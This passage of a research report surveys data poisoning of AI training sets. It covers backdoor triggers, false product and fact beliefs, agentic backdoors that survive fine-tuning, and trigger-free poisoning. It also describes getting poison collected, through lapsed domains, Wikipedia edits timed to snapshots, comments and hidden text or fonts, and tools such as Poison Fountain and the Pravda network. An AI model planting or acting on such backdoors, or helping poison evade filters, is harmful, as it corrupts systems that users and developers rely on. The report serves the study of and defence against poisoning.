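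| Parameters | All training tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift before fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 65 million | 2.6 billion | 2.6 million | 18.6 points |
| 709 million | 28.4 billion | 2.8 million | 17.6 points |

The larger model trained on 11 times as much text, which presumably included about 11 times as many sentences about Citroën and Renault. If those sentences had strongly counteracted the poison, its effect should have been much weaker, but it was about the same. So the number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the training text, even when there is no trigger.

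But the comparison has two weaknesses. The larger model may have learned more from each example, and Graf and colleagues didn't vary model size and data separately. The clean models also preferred the chosen company only slightly more than half the time, so the poisoning didn't have to reverse a strong preference. Ordinary web pages rarely say outright that one carmaker is better than the other for rough roads, so other training text may contradict these claims nearly as rarely as it contradicts a made-up trigger.

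The competition argument therefore remains plausible for facts that many pages state clearly, but the evidence suggests it is weaker for opinions, disputed subjects and claims that few people write about. A small company's product or an obscure historical figure would probably be easier to misrepresent than the capital of Australia.

### Making a model worse at everything

General degradation has even more competition, because the attacker is trying to outweigh all the clean text at once. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, studied it directly. They trained pairs of models that differed only in whether their data contained poison, then measured both models' perplexity on clean text. They define the damage as:

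Δ = (perplexity of the poisoned model / perplexity of the clean model) − 1

The damage, Δ, roughly followed a power law, Δ ≈ C · εᵃ, where ε is the poisoned share of the training tokens and C and a are fitted constants. A simple theory predicts that a should be 2, so one-tenth of the poison would do one-hundredth of the damage. Training brings the weights close to the point where the error on clean text is lowest, and a little poison moves them away from that point by a distance proportional to ε. Near that point, the error rises with the square of the distance, so the damage is proportional to ε².

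The fitted exponents were not whole numbers, and they changed with model size and during training. Halder and colleagues attribute this to rare but informative examples, which the simple theory describes poorly. They show that a simplified mathematical model with such examples produces fractional exponents, but they present the link to real language models as a hypothesis.

With any positive exponent, the damage shrinks as the poisoned share does. An activist who adds 250 documents to a dataset ten times as large should therefore expect less general damage, while an attacker planting a backdoor should not expect a weaker effect. Halder and colleagues write that they had to use larger shares of poison than backdoor studies do because they were measuring overall quality. Both C and a were higher for larger models at comparable points in training, so the results don't simply show that larger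 models are more robust.

### Does the poison outlast fine-tuning?

Developers turn a pretrained model into a chatbot by fine-tuning it. They usually train it on example conversations and then on pairs of answers, adjusting it towards the better answer in each pair. Poison in the pretraining data affects customers only if its effect on the model persists after fine-tuning.

Zhang and colleagues put their poisoned models through both stages using clean data, and three of their four attacks survived. After the trigger, some models still produced gibberish for up to 100% of prompts. A second backdoor still made models repeat private instructions from earlier in a conversation, and it worked better in larger models. The shift in beliefs about products and facts also survived. The fourth attack, a backdoor meant to make models comply with harmful requests, did not measurably survive, though the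 trigger often made the models' answers incoherent.

Souly and colleagues found that the switch to German was easier to remove. When they continued to pretrain Pythia on clean text, the attack's success rate fell slowly, at a speed that depended on how they had mixed the poison into earlier batches, in ways they couldn't explain. Fine-tuning lowered it much faster. Training Pythia on 2,000 German questions with English answers brought the rate almost to zero, and about 100 such examples brought it below 30% in GPT-3.5 Turbo. However, these examples corrected exactly the behaviour the researchers had planted, and a developer would rarely know what to correct.

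In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026) give the strongest evidence that a backdoor can survive later training. The backdoor made an agent issue a harmful command when it met the trigger. They pretrained models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, then trained them to operate a computer by typing commands. All of this later training used clean data, and it included a third stage, reinforcement learning, which rewards the agent for completing tasks.

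With 0.1% of the pretraining data poisoned and a trigger made of ordinary-looking text, the 4-billion-parameter agent issued the harmful command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.0% of test prompts after the first stage of fine-tuning, and for 92.7% after all three stages. The success rate per attempt could be much lower. If every prompt were equally vulnerable and every attempt independent, a chance of about 8% per attempt would produce the same result. But an attacker may need only one success, and an agent that many people use would provide many attempts.

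Larger models were more vulnerable, even though all three had trained on the same amount of text and poison. The final rate was 13.1% for the smallest model and 51.9% for the middle one. With a trigger made of rare symbols, the final rates were only 2.1%, 4.0% and 10.5%, so a rare trigger is not always the most effective, even if it faces the least competition. The largest model still issued the command in some cases when the poison was only 0.0005% of the data, or about 500,000 tokens. This is close to the amount in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

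As in the earlier backdoor studies, the agents worked normally without the trigger. After pretraining, the poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard tests, compared with 58.3% for the clean one.

Errors without a trigger seem less durable. In Graf and colleagues' experiment, the smallest model kept about 40% of the shift in preference after fine-tuning, but the two largest kept less than 15% when the poison was 0.1% of the data. At 1.3 billion parameters, the remaining shift was 2.6 points, which may be due to chance because they tested each pair of companies on only 20 held-out examples.

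The format of the poison also mattered. Before fine-tuning, labelled dialogue and plain text worked about equally well. After fine-tuning, the largest model showed no shift from the plain-text version, which is the format closest to what a person would normally publish on a website.

Graf and colleagues' results are hard to reconcile with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose models kept their false beliefs at sizes up to 7 billion parameters. The amount of poison doesn't explain the difference, because at a poisoning rate of 0.1%, Graf and colleagues' largest model received about 52 million poisoned tokens on a single pair of companies, compared with about 1 million per pair in the earlier study. The two groups fine-tuned on different conversations, and Zhang and colleagues added a stage of training on preferred answers. One of these differences may explain the conflicting results, but neither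 group tested this.

Direct correction probably doesn't explain the fading, because general-purpose conversations probably contain little about Citroën and Renault. Whatever the cause, a false claim that a pretrained model has learned may not reach the chatbot people use.

### Poison that never contains its trigger

A developer who learns of a trigger can search the training data for it and delete the documents that contain it. This would have removed all the poison in Souly and colleagues' pretraining experiments. SteganoBackdoor, a 2025 method, evades such a search because its poisoned text never contains the trigger. It is closer to steganography than to ordinary poisoned text, but it hides the poison in the words rather than in a file's low-order bits, so copying the text or saving it in another format would not remove it.

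Souly and colleagues describe an earlier example, by Bouaziz and colleagues, in which a model learned responses to particular prompts that appeared nowhere in its training data. Bouaziz's team used a model to compute the poison, much as Nightshade computes its perturbations.

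## Will poisoned pages and pictures be collected and kept?

Most poisoned pages and pictures never reach a training set, because dataset builders discard most of what they collect. *Olmo 3* (2025), the report on an open language model, describes keeping 3.15 billion of 252.6 billion web documents for training, or about 1 in 80. But text filters mostly select pages by how they are written, so a false statement in clear English can be about as likely to pass as a true one.

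In the experiments with 250 poisoned documents and with Nightshade, researchers put the poison directly into the training data, so they did not test whether it would be collected and kept. Outside the laboratory, a crawler has to find the material, which then has to pass every filter.

### Buying abandoned websites

Carlini and colleagues were the first to show that an attacker can guarantee that poison gets into some datasets. Their first method works on image datasets that consist of captions and links to pictures. When a website owner stops paying for a domain name, anyone can buy it and replace every picture linked there, but not the captions. The buyer can choose domains whose captions suit her.

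The group examined ten datasets, three of celebrity faces and seven of captioned pictures. In all ten, some of the links led to lapsed domains that were for sale. The table shows six of them, with the last column calculated from the others:

| Dataset | Pictures | Share on lapsed domains | Share available for $1,000 | Pictures available for $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2.3 billion | 0.29% | at least 0.01% | 232,000 |
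| COYO-700M | 747 million | 1.51% | at least 0.10% | 747,000 |
| LAION-400M | 408 million | 0.71% | at least 0.05% | 204,000 |
| Conceptual 12M | 12 million | 1.19% | at least 0.12% | 14,000 |
| Conceptual Captions | 3.3 million | 1.04% | at least 0.08% | 2,600 |
| PubFig (faces) | 60,000 | 6.48% | at least 0.32% | 190 |

At 2023 prices, $60 a year would have bought enough lapsed domains to control at least 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 41,000 pictures. Older datasets were generally more exposed, but even COYO-700M had 0.1% of its pictures on cheap lapsed domains on the day it was released. Its builders had taken nearly a year to collect the links, and some of the domains had lapsed in that time.

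The attack affects only people who download the dataset after the purchase. To count such downloads, the researchers bought six domains from each dataset and logged the requests for six months. They could have poisoned more than 800 downloads, but they answered every request with an error message instead of a picture.

"Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical" reports a test on the researchers' own copy of LAION-400M. The researchers replaced 1,000 pictures, left the captions alone and trained a model that, like CLIP, matches pictures with text. The model misclassified one chosen picture as intended 60% of the time. When the aim was to make a safety filter flag a chosen picture as sexual or otherwise unsuitable, the attack succeeded more than 90% of the time.

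Changing what a generator draws for a common word would be harder. If 0.1% of the captions in LAION-400M mention dogs, a random sample of 204,000 pictures would include only about 200 of dogs. An attacker would need about 8,000, by Nightshade's 2% relation. The attacker would have to find lapsed websites with unusually many dog pictures, or choose a rarer concept.

Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for domains with both a new owner and changed pictures, which could be a sign that somebody had already used the method. They found one, owned by a speculator who was showing advertisements.

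### Editing Wikipedia just before a snapshot

The second method targets datasets built from Wikipedia's official snapshots. A snapshot permanently keeps any false edit that is live when it is taken, even if a volunteer removes the edit from the page a minute later. Volunteers usually remove vandalism within minutes, so a false edit made at a random time is unlikely to reach a training set.

At the time of the study, English Wikipedia began a snapshot on the 1st and 20th of each month and copied the articles in a fixed order. The researchers could use the timing of earlier snapshots to predict when a given article would be copied, usually to within about 30 minutes. They also measured how quickly volunteers had reversed edits over 18 months. They estimated from these records that an attacker could get false edits into 6.5% of English articles if Wikipedia didn't block her or limit how fast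 she could edit. Estimates for other languages ranged from about 1% to 25%.

The researchers calculated the 6.5% figure without making any edits themselves. Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks supply only 0.04% of the text in Olmo 3's training mix, but that is 4.2 million documents.

### Which fixes have dataset builders adopted?

A builder can prevent the first attack by publishing a cryptographic hash with each link. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a file, and it changes if even one bit of the file does. The downloader calculates the hash again and discards any picture that doesn't match. After Carlini and colleagues contacted the builders, six datasets began including hashes: the four LAION collections in the study, Conceptual Captions and Conceptual 12M. The group also gave img2dataset, the most popular downloader, an option to check hashes. Three other datasets, released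 in 2023 after the group first published its findings, had no hashes.

The check also rejects pictures that websites have resized or recompressed, which happens often. Of the 3.3 million pictures in Conceptual Captions, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A developer who required a match would lose 62% of the available pictures, and presumably almost all of those are harmless. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more of them, but an attacker can design a picture to match it.

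If an illustrator replaces an old picture with a Nightshade version, the hash check will reject it because the new file no longer matches the recorded hash. The check doesn't catch a picture she altered before anyone collected it, because the builder calculates the hash from the altered file.

The group proposed two fixes for Wikipedia. It could copy articles in random order over 24 hours when making a snapshot, which would protect about 90% of them from vandalism timed to the snapshot. It could also hold each snapshot for a day and apply any corrections trusted editors made in that time. Researchers at Wikimedia, which runs the site, acknowledged the problem, but the paper doesn't report that Wikipedia adopted either fix.

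### How much text do the filters discard?

No list of links guarantees entry for an ordinary web page. Olmo 3's developers began with 104 Common Crawl snapshots and reduced them in these steps:

| Step | Share removed | Documents left |
|---|---|---|
| Starting pool | | 252.6 billion |
| Blocked sites, very short or long pages, too many symbols, internal repetition, spam phrases, languages other than English | 84.6% | 38.8 billion |
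| Exact copies | 67% | 12.8 billion |
| Near-copies | 23% | 9.8 billion |
| Repeated passages of 500 bytes or more | 14% of the text | 9.7 billion |
| Selection by quality and topic | 67% (calculated) | 3.15 billion |

The overall figure of 1 in 80 understates the chance that an original English page will be kept, because many of the discarded pages are copies or in other languages. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Anti-AI in the Wild*, rebuilt the filters behind three text datasets, FineWeb, C4 and DCLM, and ran 1,904 unfiltered Common Crawl pages through them. FineWeb's filters kept 8.7% of the pages, C4's kept 15.3% and DCLM's kept 0.2%. Of the pages that passed the language filter, FineWeb's filters kept 33% and C4's kept 47%.

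Builders don't choose these filters for their ability to find errors, so a filter can pass their tests without removing any false statements. Hugging Face's *FineWeb* explains that, for each proposed filter, its developers trained two otherwise identical models, one on filtered text and one on unfiltered text, and compared their scores on standard tests.

DCLM's last step scores each page for quality using a small model called a classifier. According to *FLUX* (2026), which describes a competing set of filters, DCLM's developers trained the classifier on plain-language explanations from the forum ELI5 and on instructions and answers from the OpenHermes collection. A confident but wrong explanation may resemble this material as closely as a correct one.

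### Which kinds of poison do the filters catch?

The same study by Zhang and colleagues tested real poison. They collected 2,000 samples of the text and code that Poison Fountain supplies for crawlers. They also generated word salad, the kind of text that some crawler traps produce, by choosing each word from those that followed the preceding words in a sample of real text. The table shows how much of each the filters kept:

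| Material | FineWeb | C4 | DCLM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered Common Crawl pages, all languages | 8.7% | 15.3% | 0.2% |
| Word salad based on web text | 6.7% | 3.6% | 2.0% |
| Poison Fountain text | 13.0% | 50.8% | 0.1% |
| Genuine technical documentation | 0.3% | 55.3% | 0.2% |

Filters removed most of the word salad, though often because of its layout. When the researchers put similar text into web pages, 92% of the pages passed FineWeb's filters if their paragraphs ended with full stops, but only 16% passed without them. A perplexity filter, which removes text that a reference model predicts poorly, would be more reliable. It rejected about 99% of the word salad once the researchers had stripped out the page code, but none of the three datasets uses such a filter. Random characters should be easier to catch with rules about symbols and language, because they lack even normal words.

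**Repeated pages.** Duplicate removal catches pages that an attacker posts on many sites, but not those from Poison Fountain, which generates a new text for every request. None of the errors the researchers confirmed appeared twice in the 2,000 responses. This probably makes the service less effective at teaching a particular falsehood, since a model trained on a false claim only once is unlikely to repeat it instead of the truth. To teach one error and avoid duplicate removal, an attacker would have to repeat the same claim in different words.

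**Fluent false statements.** Three people checked 158 of Poison Fountain's texts and found at least one error in 70% of them, such as an invented sports team. FineWeb's filters kept 27 of the 158, and 23 of those contained errors. The filters rejected most of the text overall, but almost entirely because of a rule that most words must contain a letter. Poison Fountain mostly imitates technical documentation, which is full of numbers and symbols, and FineWeb rejected genuine documentation even more often, as the table shows. A perplexity filter wouldn't help, because Poison Fountain's text was easier for the reference model to predict than real web text. DCLM's classifier, used on its own, kept 43% of the poisoned text and only 11% of genuine English pages.

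**Faulty code.** The researchers ran Poison Fountain's code through the filters behind StarCoder2, an open programming model. The filters kept 93.6% of it, compared with 95.0% of ordinary code from the hosting site GitHub. Two-thirds of the poisoned programs had faults such as reversed logic, but nearly all were grammatically valid, and the filters check little else. However, StarCoder2's builders collected code from public repositories, so someone would have to upload the faulty programs there rather than show them to crawlers on a website.

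Developers can also block whole domains. This works against sites already known to serve poisoned content, but blocking Poison Fountain's own domain would miss the ordinary websites that pass its text to crawlers under their own addresses. Developers could find some of these sites by reading the forums where people announce them.

A few developers now try to judge accuracy. *JoyAI-LLM Flash* (2026), a report on another language model, describes scoring every web document on factual accuracy, grammar, depth and several other qualities, and keeping the documents with high combined scores. It is hard to know how well this works. When Zhang and colleagues asked six language models to find the errors in Poison Fountain's output, the best agreed with the human verdict on 80% of documents, and all six often missed faulty logic. None of the six was among the strongest models of 2026. A stronger one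 might do better, but running it on billions of pages would be expensive.

### Poison in other people's comment sections

An attacker can reach many more pages by posting comments on other people's websites. Graf and colleagues estimated the chance that such a comment reaches a training set by multiplying three probabilities:

P(included) = P(page has comments) × P(extraction keeps the comment) × P(page passes the filters)

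The researchers found comments on 3.4% of about 182,000 Common Crawl pages. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages, and the extraction program kept 71.9% of the poisoned comments. Of the remaining pages, 28.8% passed Olmo 3's general rules, 40.4% of those passed its language checks, and 47.1% of those passed its quality classifier, so 5.5% passed all three. Multiplying these rates (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055) suggests that a poisoned comment could get through extraction and filtering on about 0.13% of all pages.

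At that rate, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 random pages to get 250 poisoned documents into the dataset, or about 6,300 if they tried only pages with comments (calculated from the same figures). Both numbers are probably too low, because the estimate leaves out spam filters and moderators, and in a separate count, only 23% of pages with comments let people post without an account. A crawler would also have to visit the page again after the comment appeared.

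The filters passed 7.2% of pages with their original comments and 5.5% of poisoned pages, so the poison itself made little difference. Graf and colleagues also asked GPT-4.1 to rewrite the comments repeatedly to get past the filters, but this didn't significantly raise the pass rate.

Buying advertisements doesn't get poisoned text into Common Crawl, which saves a page's code without running the scripts that advertising networks use to load their content. The researchers found no text advertisements in more than a million advertising slots.

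### Hidden text

A writer can hide poisoned text on a web page so that human readers still see a correct page. This is the closest that text comes to hiding data in a picture's low-order bits. Extraction can turn the hidden text into ordinary words, though, while a training program never decodes a sentence hidden in a picture's low-order bits.

*ExpShield* (2024) proposes several ways to protect web text from crawlers. A writer can insert characters with no width, replace letters with lookalikes from another alphabet, or use the page's styling to make text tiny or move it off the screen. Text can also go in HTML comments, notes in the page's code that browsers don't display, but extraction programs normally discard these.

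Altered fonts are more elaborate. A computer stores each character as a number, and the font determines which shape to draw for it. *Invisible Prompts, Visible Threats* (2025), which studies attacks on finished chatbots, explains that many fonts find the shape by adding an offset d to the character's number:

shape number = character number + d

The digit 8 has the number 56, and 9 has the number 57. If a writer reduces the offset for 9 so that 57 leads to the same shape as 56, every stored 9 looks like an 8. She can then store "The British founded Sydney in 1799" and apply the altered font to the date. Visitors see the correct date, 1788, but the crawler copies 1799.

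Some dataset builders also apply Unicode normalisation, which converts different codes for the same character into one standard code. The next table is inferred from how these programs work. Nobody appears to have measured how much hidden text survives in a released training set.

| Method | After text extraction | After Unicode normalisation | Effect on other users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invisible characters | Usually still there | Usually still there, unless a separate step deletes them | Screen readers may mispronounce the words, and searches may miss them |
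| Lookalike letters | Still there | Stronger forms convert decorative letters, but not Cyrillic ones | The same |
| Text hidden by styling | May appear as ordinary text, unless the program recognises the styling | No change | Screen readers read out text that is tiny or off the screen |
| Altered font | The stored characters remain and the font is lost | No change | Screen readers and search engines get the false version |

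Invisible and lookalike characters are poor ways to teach a model a falsehood. An invisible character in the middle of "Sydney" makes the tokenizer split the word into unusual pieces, and what the model learns about those pieces may not carry over to the normal spelling. A page full of such characters may also fail the language filter, as may a page that uses a font to scramble the whole alphabet, because its stored text is nonsense. These methods therefore mostly keep a page out of training.

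Hidden styling and a few altered characters can put a fluent false sentence into scraped text, but a screen reader may also read it aloud to a blind visitor. Search engines may show it in results, or treat the hidden text as spam and rank the page lower. A news site or a shop would lose more from this than it could expect to gain.

Some kinds of hidden text never reach the model. *FontCode* (2017) describes storing a message in slight changes to the shapes of letters. Text extraction discards the shapes and keeps only the characters, much as JPEG compression overwrites the low-order bits of a picture.

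### Are developers moving away from the open web?

Open web pages made up 76% of the text in *Olmo 3*'s main training mix. Academic PDFs supplied 14%, code 7% and mathematical web pages most of the rest. JoyAI-LLM Flash was also trained on web pages, code and PDFs, along with large amounts of synthetic data, which is text written by a language model.

One common way to make synthetic training data is to have a model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose. This removes most of the oddities that backdoors depend on but keeps most plausible falsehoods. Graf and colleagues tested it with GPT-4o-mini on pages containing different kinds of poison. Random characters survived in 1.2% of the rewritten pages, and the trigger for a backdoor in 6.7%. Claims that one company was better than another survived in 65%, because the model treated them as part of the content it was supposed to preserve.

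Some developers license archives from news publishers and stock-photo agencies. A stranger can't add a page to a licensed archive, though a contributor to a photo agency could upload altered pictures. People can review the small datasets used for fine-tuning, but not billions of web pages. Olmo 3's developers used human annotators to decide which kinds of PDF were too private to include, and used a classifier to score the quality of web pages.

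Careful selection can also increase the effect of poison that gets through. Olmo 3's developers deliberately repeated text from sources they considered valuable. Their training mix contains about three times as much code as the source collection, so the model saw each program about three times on average. A faulty program that passed the filters would be repeated too.

Whether a page is used for training also depends on when it was published. Olmo 3's web text ends in December 2024, a year before its report came out, while JoyAI-LLM Flash used pages collected up to October 2025, about six months before its report. Both reports give these dates, but the best-known commercial models come with far less documentation, so a writer usually can't tell whether a page she published last year was eligible for training.

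## What have site owners and activists tried, and has any released model changed?

Site owners and activists have fed crawlers faulty code and nonsense, and propagandists have published millions of articles that chatbots might absorb. Some of this material has reached public archives of web text. Nobody appears to have shown that any of it changed a released model. Live search better explains the best-known cases of chatbots repeating planted falsehoods.

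### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain is an anonymously run source of corrupted text and code. The technology news site The Register first reported on it in January 2026. According to Futurism, The Register's source said the people behind it work for major US AI companies, but nobody appears to have confirmed this independently.

The people behind the project want to degrade AI models generally. In a statement on its website, they agree with the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton that machine intelligence threatens the human species, and write that they "want to inflict damage on machine intelligence systems". The Register's source said that nothing can stop a technology that has already spread worldwide, and called the project a weapon.

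A website that takes part handles a crawler's request in four steps:

1. The crawler asks for a page.
2. The owner's server compares the request with a rule, such as a list of the names that crawlers use to identify themselves.
3. If the request matches, the server fetches a newly generated text or program from Poison Fountain.
4. The server sends it to the crawler under the site's own address, as if it were one of the site's pages.

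Human visitors get the real page, and so does a crawler that passes itself off as an ordinary browser.

Zhang and colleagues, who ran Poison Fountain's output through the filters behind FineWeb and other datasets, also studied how the project operates. Its developer posts ready-made settings for common web servers and announced 11 new versions of the generator between February and June 2026. Site owners didn't have to install the new versions because the text comes from the developer's server, but this also means they don't control what their sites send out. One commenter in atomic128's *Poison Fountain*, a discussion on the forum Hacker News, warned that site owners could end up hosting material that the server's operators don't want to host themselves.

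Other sites only link to the poison. *Discourse Poison Fountain*, an add-on for forum software, puts hidden links on every page that logged-out visitors see. By default, it also lists the linked pages in robots.txt, the file for parts of a site that crawlers should avoid, so it poisons only crawlers that ignore the file.

Another commenter posted a sample of the code. The program calculates how large the Earth looks from a satellite, as an angle θ that depends on the Earth's radius R and the satellite's altitude h:

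θ = arcsin(R / (R + h))

With the correct radius of 6,371 kilometres and an altitude of 552, the angle is about 67°. The poisoned program sets the radius to 7,381 kilometres and subtracts the altitude instead of adding it. The program then stops with an error because it calculates the arcsine of 7,381 / 6,829, which doesn't exist for a ratio greater than 1. A developer who ran scraped programs before training on them would catch this fault, but not a fault that only produced a wrong answer.

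A third commenter questioned whether the 250-document experiment supports the project's approach, because those documents all paired the same trigger with the same response, while Poison Fountain's errors differ every time. Others expected AI companies to filter the material out. No major developer appears to have responded publicly to the project.

### How much of the poison do crawlers collect?

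Poison Fountain seems to have few active supporters. Zhang and colleagues searched 931,640 posts from 25 Reddit communities and found 3,312 that proposed or discussed a concrete action against AI. Not counting Nightshade, 151 of these concerned data poisoning, and 59 of those came from Poison Fountain's own community, where the developer wrote more than half of all posts. By comparison, over a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025. Reddit posts are only a rough guide, since a site owner can set up Poison Fountain without telling anyone.

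The group also looked for the output in Common Crawl. They identified eight public addresses that Reddit users had disclosed as serving generated pages to crawlers, and searched six monthly snapshots from January to June 2026. Three of the addresses had output in the archive:

| Source | Pages captured | Distinct documents |
|---|---|---|
| Poison Fountain | 14 | 14 |
| Nepenthes, a crawler trap | 511 | 495 |
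| A blogger's home-made crawler trap | 179 | 55 |

The developers of the three tools run these addresses themselves. Common Crawl had no record of the only independent Poison Fountain site among the eight. Two of the others kept their own output out of the archive, because one blocked AI crawlers and the other returned only notices that the crawler had made too many requests.

If each snapshot holds roughly 3 billion pages, as it did when LAION used them, 14 documents are fewer than one page in a billion. The project hopes to serve a terabyte of poison a day by the end of 2026, but that target doesn't measure how much of it anyone keeps.

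Common Crawl could contain many more poisoned pages. The eight addresses are only the ones people disclosed, and researchers can't find any others by searching for a known sentence, because Poison Fountain generates new text for every request. AI companies' own crawlers may also have collected more poisoned pages than Common Crawl did, but the companies don't publish what they fetch.

Faulty code can also enter training sets through public repositories. A tool called Slopinator packages Poison Fountain's programs as projects and uploads them to GitHub. Zhang and colleagues didn't test it, because they would have had to upload poisoned projects themselves. Nobody appears to have counted how many such projects exist.

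### Crawler traps

Crawler traps, also called tarpits, mainly waste a crawler's time and bandwidth by leading it through generated pages that link to more generated pages. The three best-known traps differ in whether their text would also corrupt a model.

**Nepenthes**, which a developer released in January 2025, lets a site owner set up a maze of pages in one part of a site. It doesn't try to recognise crawlers, so it traps anything that follows a link into the maze. It sends each page slowly to keep the crawler waiting, and fills the pages with nonsense text that could in principle degrade a model trained on it. It can also trap a search engine's crawler, so the owner risks losing visitors.

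**Iocaine** runs behind a site's public-facing server and sorts visitors' requests. Vinyl Cache's *Iocaine*, an installation guide, explains that the server forwards each request to Iocaine unchanged. If Iocaine returns the code 421, the server delivers the real page. Otherwise, it delivers whatever Iocaine has generated, usually strings of words and links. The check adds work to every request, including requests for pages that the server could have delivered instantly from memory. Some owners also use this maze of generated pages to detect crawlers. No real page has an address inside the maze, so they assume that anything requesting such an address is a crawler and block the network it came from.

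Cloudflare introduced **AI Labyrinth** in March 2025. It adds hidden links to a customer's pages, and crawlers that follow them reach pages written by a language model. Cloudflare said at the launch that these pages contain real scientific facts unrelated to the customer's site, because it didn't want to spread misinformation. AI Labyrinth is therefore not a poisoning tool, although text written by a language model can contain accidental errors. The links also help Cloudflare identify the crawlers that follow them.

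Zhang and colleagues measured how long a maze can occupy a crawler by running Iocaine on their own computers next to an ordinary site with similar pages. Their crawler finished the ordinary site after 395 requests. In the maze, each request revealed an average of 4.37 new addresses, and 5,053 were still unvisited when the researchers stopped the crawler after 1,500 requests. A crawler without a limit would never finish. One that takes at most 1,500 pages from any site would waste 1,500 requests on the maze and then move on, and it could download from thousands of other sites while waiting for slow pages.

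Text from a crawler trap has reached at least one released training dataset. In 2025, Common Crawl captured 53 pages of the Nepenthes maze in crawls early enough for FineWeb to include. Zhang and colleagues searched the FineWeb data from two of these crawls, which had captured 36 of the pages, and found one Nepenthes page among more than 443 million documents. It contains phrases such as "the Red Sox against the Dutch, was largely outside of the population", yet FineWeb's language filter classified it as English with 98.5% confidence. A single page of nonsense could hardly have a measurable effect on a model.

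FineWeb's filters accepted 69% of the archived pages from the blogger's trap, compared with 3% of those from Nepenthes, because the blogger's pages are laid out like ordinary articles. But the trap showed the same small set of pages under many addresses, so removing duplicates would discard most of its output.

### The Pravda network

The largest known attempt to influence chatbots through published text is probably the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the sites only republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. The American Sunlight Project, a research group, counted 3.6 million articles in 2024 and suspected that the network was aimed at chatbots rather than people. The sites have few human readers, and The Decoder reports that one had fewer than 1,000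 visitors a day. Publishing falsehoods in bulk so that chatbots repeat them is known as LLM grooming.

Two audits in 2025 tested whether chatbots repeat the network's claims. *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global ‘News’ Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) tested ten chatbots for NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025) tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Grok from Manchester and Bern, entering each prompt four times per chatbot in each city, which gave 416 answers.

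| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| When | March 2025 (published) | April 2025 (tested) |
| Material | 15 false stories that the network had spread | 13 prompts: 5 from the NewsGuard audit, 3 on widely debunked claims and 5 on obscure claims from Pravda sites |
| Answers that repeated the false claim | 33.5% | 5% |
| Answers that debunked it | 48.2% | Not counted separately |
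| Answers that gave no clear verdict | 18.2% | Not counted separately |
| Answers that cited a Pravda site | | 8% |

The gap between 33.5% and 5% comes partly from the choice of chatbots and questions. Alyukov and colleagues criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts, for using obscure ones designed to get past the chatbots' safeguards, and for counting answers that flagged a claim as false among those that repeated it. NewsGuard's results have a separate category for debunked claims, but outsiders can't check how NewsGuard sorted the answers without seeing them. The second audit used only 13 prompts on a single day. Results varied between chatbots, and Gemini repeated false claims in 13.5% of its answers.

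Neither audit shows whether the chatbots learned the claims in training or found them by live search. Sadeghi and Blachez wrote of the NewsGuard audit that the network was infiltrating the chatbots' "retrieved data", which refers to search. In a later summary of her research, Sadeghi defines grooming as publishing poor material at scale so that AI systems retrieve and synthesise it. Some news reports, including Meduza's *Russian disinformation network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025), nevertheless treated the NewsGuard audit as proof that the claims had entered training.

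When a chatbot gives a working link to a Pravda article, it most likely found the article through search. In the second audit, 34 answers cited Pravda sites, almost all of them from Copilot, and only four used the links to support a false claim. All but a few of the citations came in response to narrow questions on subjects that reputable outlets hadn't covered. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* concludes that the cause is usually a "data void", a topic on which a search finds little except unreliable pages. According to the paper, if grooming had worked, the citations would have appeared across all kinds of questions.

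The evidence for search is good, but the argument against training is weaker. Poisoned training data should also work best on obscure subjects, because few accurate pages compete with it. A model that learned a claim in training could also repeat it without citing anything. The contrast between grooming and data voids mixes up motive and mechanism, since a propagandist can fill a data void on purpose. Lawfare similarly describes fringe sites repeating a story in the same distinctive terms until AI systems that summarise the web pick it up.

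The effect on search may also have been temporary. In an informal retest published by the University of Technology Sydney in November 2025, ChatGPT and Copilot rejected two of the false stories NewsGuard had tested and cited no Pravda sites (UTS, 2025). The writer called the test anecdotal, but such quick changes are easier to explain if the problem lay in which pages the chatbots retrieved.

The Pravda articles could affect a model through training. If all 3.6 million had been in Olmo 3's starting pool of 252.6 billion web documents, they would have made up about 0.0014% of it. In the medical misinformation experiment, a similar share of the training tokens had a measurable effect. But the Pravda articles cover many subjects in many languages, and duplicate removal would discard many of them because they copy other sites.

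That copying also makes the network's influence hard to isolate. If a model repeats a Kremlin claim with search turned off, it may have learned the claim from Russian state media rather than from Pravda. A simple test could mislead even on open models, which anyone can download and run without a search tool. *Friend or Foe?* (2026) tested several of them on Russian disinformation. When asked in Russian, a model adapted for Ukrainian resisted the false claims least, and one adapted for Russian rejected them most strongly. The paper attributes the differences mainly to the languages and texts in the training data and to the format of the questions, not to where a model comes from.

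At least one developer has acted on the threat. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes removing the Pravda network's domains, along with other sites under EU sanctions, from the training data of an open language model. The developers also filtered Russian-language pages by topic, because Russian law suppresses alternative views on some subjects. But DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found that Wikipedia articles cite Pravda sites. Blocking those sites wouldn't remove a false sentence that a Wikipedia editor had based on one of them.

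### A planted joke, and a test for training

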